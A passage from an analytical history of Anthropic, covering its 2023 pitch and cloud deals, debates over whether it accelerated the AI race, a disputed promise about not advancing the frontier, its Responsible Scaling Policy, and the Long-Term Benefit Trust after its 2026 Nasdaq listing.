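The prospectus also shows that Amazon and Google played only a small part in selling Claude at first. Cloud companies' marketplaces, such as Amazon's Bedrock, brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, or about $4.5 million, and 48% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's spending commitments had also grown, to at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, and it owed the money whether or not it used the computing. The commitments were more than four times the roughly $51 billion that the two companies had invested by the time of the listing. In 2023, commitments and investments had been about equal. Anthropic could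 now expect customers to pay much of the bill, but if demand fell, it would still owe the full amount to two of its competitors.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each in an offering that raised $93.5 billion, including $12.2 billion from extra shares that the banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. The shares opened at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly 375 times its Series C valuation, although part of that increase was money from later investors.

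### What a pitch and a contract leave out

Anthropic wrote the 2023 deck to raise money, and start-up investors like to hear that the winner will take everything. The company may have believed its prediction about an uncatchable lead, or it may have picked the most attractive version of a vaguer hope. "Core Views", written for the public that same spring, emphasised caution and the danger of races. Each document suited its readers, so neither reliably shows what Anthropic's leaders told one another. The deck is better evidence of what they were prepared to promise and what investors might later expect.

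The contracts are binding, but the formal rights they list don't show how much influence an investor has. Anthropic published many of its agreements with its prospectus, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts of them blacked out. One agreement lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic revenue targets, which are secret. An investor with that power can push a company to grow faster without voting.

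No such term is known from the 2023 deals. But the CMA removed several of Amazon's rights from its published decision, along with the share of Anthropic's computing that came from Amazon in 2023. That share would be the best single measure of how dependent Anthropic was on Amazon. In the winter of 2023, Anthropic was still waiting for $2.75 billion from Amazon, so it had good reason to keep Amazon happy until the money arrived. If that affected any of Anthropic's decisions, the evidence would not be in a contract.

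## Did Anthropic speed up the race it warned about? Testimony and argument

Any judgment about whether Anthropic made its rivals move faster depends on what people inside the companies remember and on guesses about what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed, because slides and contracts can't show it.

Critics accuse Anthropic of alarming OpenAI into launching ChatGPT, of intensifying competition with its products and fundraising in 2023, and of breaking an assurance that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Someone could accept any one of these charges and reject the others.

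### Whether Claude hastened ChatGPT

When Anthropic posted a summary of "Core Views" on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, one commenter suggested that withholding Claude had not worked. The commenter believed that OpenAI employees had learned what Claude could do while Anthropic was still holding it back, and estimated about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude.

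The claim that Anthropic sped up the development of ChatGPT is weak. OpenAI published the main training method behind it in early 2022, and Anthropic trained the first Claude only that spring. Reporting gives more support to the claim that Anthropic sped up ChatGPT's release. Kevin Roose wrote in the New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 and some chatbots in early 2023, until executives worried that rivals would upstage them. In mid-November 2022, they told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, using an older model. A year later, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel identified the rival as Anthropic in The Atlantic, reporting that rumours of its chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022, before OpenAI's leaders ordered the launch.

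Fear of Anthropic probably helped bring ChatGPT forward, but perhaps only by a few months, since OpenAI meant to release chatbots with GPT-4 anyway. OpenAI's executives also wanted feedback from users to improve GPT-4. Another LessWrong reply pointed out that the decision was OpenAI's, and ranked a lab's choices by how much they speed up AI. Building nothing speeds it up least, followed by building in secret, then building something that competitors hear about, with a public release near the top. Anthropic tried to build quietly, but its competitors seem to have heard about it.

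*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took a kinder view of the delay, treating it as a costly signal. Any company can say it cares about safety, so outsiders learn little from the claim. They learn more if a company gives up, say, $100 million to avoid a rushed release, because a company that cared only about profit would have kept the money. The report argued that Anthropic had made its concern about racing more credible by waiting for a rival to release a comparable model and accepting the lost revenue.

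But the delay could only work as a signal if people knew about it, and Anthropic did not explain it publicly until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. Anyone at OpenAI who heard about Claude in the autumn of 2022 heard about a competing product, which was nearly the opposite of the intended message. It is also hard to say how much Anthropic knew it was giving up, because few people expected a chatbot to become so popular. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that the company had also been unsure about Claude's safety, and a delay for further testing would have been sensible even without competitors.

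Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, objected to the unflattering comparison. Their quarrel was part of the background when the board briefly removed him the following month.

### Whether its products and fundraising intensified the race

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, complained in April 2023 that "Core Views" did not discuss anyone's incentives. He wrote that the founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to go faster, and that Anthropic had not explained why it would resist. He also quoted "Oliver at Lightcone", evidently Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong. Habryka thought the plan depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and that without such trust the company was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

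Amodei accepted part of this. "The costs are not zero," he told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, but added that "we didn't cause the big acceleration" of the previous winter. He thought Google's reaction to ChatGPT might have mattered ten times more than anything else. Asked whether Anthropic was drawing physicists into AI, he said that building frontier models also caused chips to exist, and that "at the margin, you're bidding things up". He thought much of that, but not all, would have happened anyway.

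He was right about the start of the acceleration. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Google was already rushing to release its own chatbot before Anthropic opened Claude to customers. With $41 million of sales in 2023, Anthropic can't have taken much business from either. If an Anthropic product did make a rival move sooner, it was most likely in the contest over context windows, though this is uncertain.

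The fundraising probably had a larger effect, but it's arguable whether it sped the race up or slowed it down. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a 2024 forum post, defends the company by arguing that a strong Claude slowed OpenAI down, because investors pay most for a monopoly. If OpenAI had the only excellent model, it might raise some sum X. With several comparable labs, each might raise X/3, and all of them would expect lower profits.

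The argument works only if total investment in frontier AI stayed about the same, and in 2023 it probably didn't. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so Amazon probably wouldn't have put its $4 billion into OpenAI. It might have backed another start-up or spent more on its own models. Google would presumably have spent some of its money internally, possibly on frontier models too. If even half of the $6 billion was new to frontier AI, OpenAI would have had to lose $3 billion of investment for the total to stay level, and nothing suggests that it did.

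The comparison is even harder because it depends on what the founders would have done otherwise. Several of them built GPT-3, and if they had stayed at OpenAI, it would have had more talent and a stronger faction arguing for caution. Nobody can say which would have mattered more. I estimate that Anthropic sped up AI development somewhat in 2023, mainly by bringing in capital, and that the race would have been fierce even without it.

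Later critics are harsher. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, signed too. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, the nonprofit's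 director, as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Because the signatories include someone who favors speed, the signatures are better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of its effect on the race. The statement is also about Anthropic as it was in 2026.

Amodei himself conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that although a race to the top works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thought Anthropic's record justified the strategy despite many mistakes.

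### The disputed assurance

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that its largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests. The company also said that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Some people were startled, because they thought Anthropic had told them it would stay slightly behind the frontier.

Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in the Series A, was one of them. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum discussion from later that year, Amodei gave him the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, recalled a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. In Branwen's account, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only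 its second-best, and would wait for somebody else to go first. According to a second-hand account, Nishad Singh, the FTX executive who took part in the Series B, had a similar impression.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in the replies to *Anthropic AI made the right call* that he had talked regularly with senior staff before he joined and had never heard any of them say this. He attributed the belief to "an honest miscommunication" that grew as people repeated it. Another participant cited an Anthropic employee who said the idea was widespread in 2022. Hubinger answered that the employee meant general thinking about when to release models, and that nobody had presented it as a promise.

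No written promise has come to light. In March 2022 Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than other labs. He wanted to do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". "Core Views" doesn't require Anthropic to stay behind rivals. After Claude 3, a participant in the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* discussion asked Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The participant reported that Anthropic said no, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out.

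The test results were less clear. Anthropic's main comparison used the original GPT-4, which was a year old. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged higher reported scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on the tests both models had taken. On an independent test of 267 word puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. Opus may have led on graduate-level science questions, for which GPT-4 Turbo had no published score. If Anthropic did break an assurance with Claude 3, it did so by a small margin, smaller than it claimed in its marketing.

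People disagree partly because they treat publishing research, releasing models and training them as the same thing. Anthropic generally did not publish research aimed at making models more capable. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that only a few employees knew each of its "compute multipliers", design changes that make training more efficient. Moskovitz and Branwen both recalled limits on releases, but neither recalled a promise not to train the strongest model. Their accounts are therefore strictly compatible with Anthropic's hope, stated in its pitch deck, of training the best models of 2025 and 2026. But it is hard to believe that investors would have paid billions for a lead in models that the company did not plan to release, and the ChatGPT episode suggests that even an unreleased model can alarm competitors.

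Moskovitz and Branwen are independent witnesses, and Branwen's version fits what Anthropic did with Claude 1 and Claude 2. Most likely, Amodei described a real strategy in 2022, his listeners took it as firmer than he meant, and the company dropped it after ChatGPT without telling them. That would fall short of his own standard, though it would not make him a liar. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that a company should set the right expectations and meet them, "so no one is surprised by what you're doing".

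### What the founders said in their defence

In 2023 Amodei's main defence was still that safety research needs frontier models. His example on the Dwarkesh Podcast was debate, a method from 2018 in which two models argue and a person judges between them. The idea was easy to state, but early attempts failed because the models could not argue coherently enough for a person to judge. He thought inventing such methods was a small fraction of the work, most of which was trying them on capable models. If staying at the frontier became too expensive, Anthropic could use weaker models, but he doubted it would learn much from them.

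Access to strong models also gave the founders something to tell governments. Before Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023, Anthropic had spent about six months working with biosecurity specialists to test whether models could help someone carry out a biological attack. The models usually, but not always, failed at the steps that textbooks leave out, and Amodei warned that models might enable large-scale attacks within two or three years. The same month, Jack Clark told the UN Security Council that governments should not leave the development of AI to companies and needed to be able to test it themselves. An outside group could have given both warnings, but it would have needed a company's permission to run the same tests.

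The race to the top was the more ambitious defence. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei described how it works through hiring, and denied that it meant building safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then "become much more interested". In 2023 he had described the same thing happening with research into models' inner workings. This is plausible, since laboratories compete hard for researchers, but it is his own account of his success. Scaling policies offer a better test, because anyone can read them.

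### The Responsible Scaling Policy and its imitators

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its Claude models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic would then need much stronger security and stricter tests before release. The company would pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen these limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI.

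Anthropic's policy also says that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", as the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* discussion quotes it. But the policy still allowed Anthropic to outpace its rivals with a model it considered safe.

The thresholds left plenty of room for progress. Anthropic promised to run a full set of danger tests whenever "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computation, grew fourfold. Doubling both the computation and the efficiency of training would trigger the tests. In June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in an internal programming test, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus, without reaching the threshold.

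The best evidence that the race to the top worked is that rivals adopted safety policies after Anthropic did. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because an independent testing group, now called METR, had promoted the idea, and the British government had asked leading laboratories to set out their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. But Anthropic's policy came first, and OpenAI's had a similar structure.

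Companies copied the document fairly quickly, but the policies held up less well. Two of the leading companies loosened theirs when restraint threatened to hurt their business. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. He may have been right, but competitors had been racing ahead in 2023 too, and the original exception was for an emergency, not ordinary competition.

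By September 2026, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that all AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In November he proposed legislation that included audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. His position is coherent if slowing down only works when everyone does it. It also implies that a good example and market pressure had not been enough.

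### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic publicly described its other safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, on the same day as the scaling policy. Daniela Amodei had said in 2022 that the company might put its mission before profit if, for example, it thought a language model was unsafe. She said it could then do more research instead of selling the model, and shareholders could not successfully sue over the lost profit.

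Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that every traditional investor looked at the trust, and that some were alarmed that "this body of random people" could act against shareholders' interests. He said talking with investors helped settle expectations on both sides. However, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

The trust kept its right to elect a majority of directors after the stock market listing, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want it to go faster, which was the danger people worried about most in 2023. It does much less if the founders themselves decide that Anthropic has to stay ahead. The check would then have to come from the directors the trustees elect, and those directors would need to be willing to overrule the founders.
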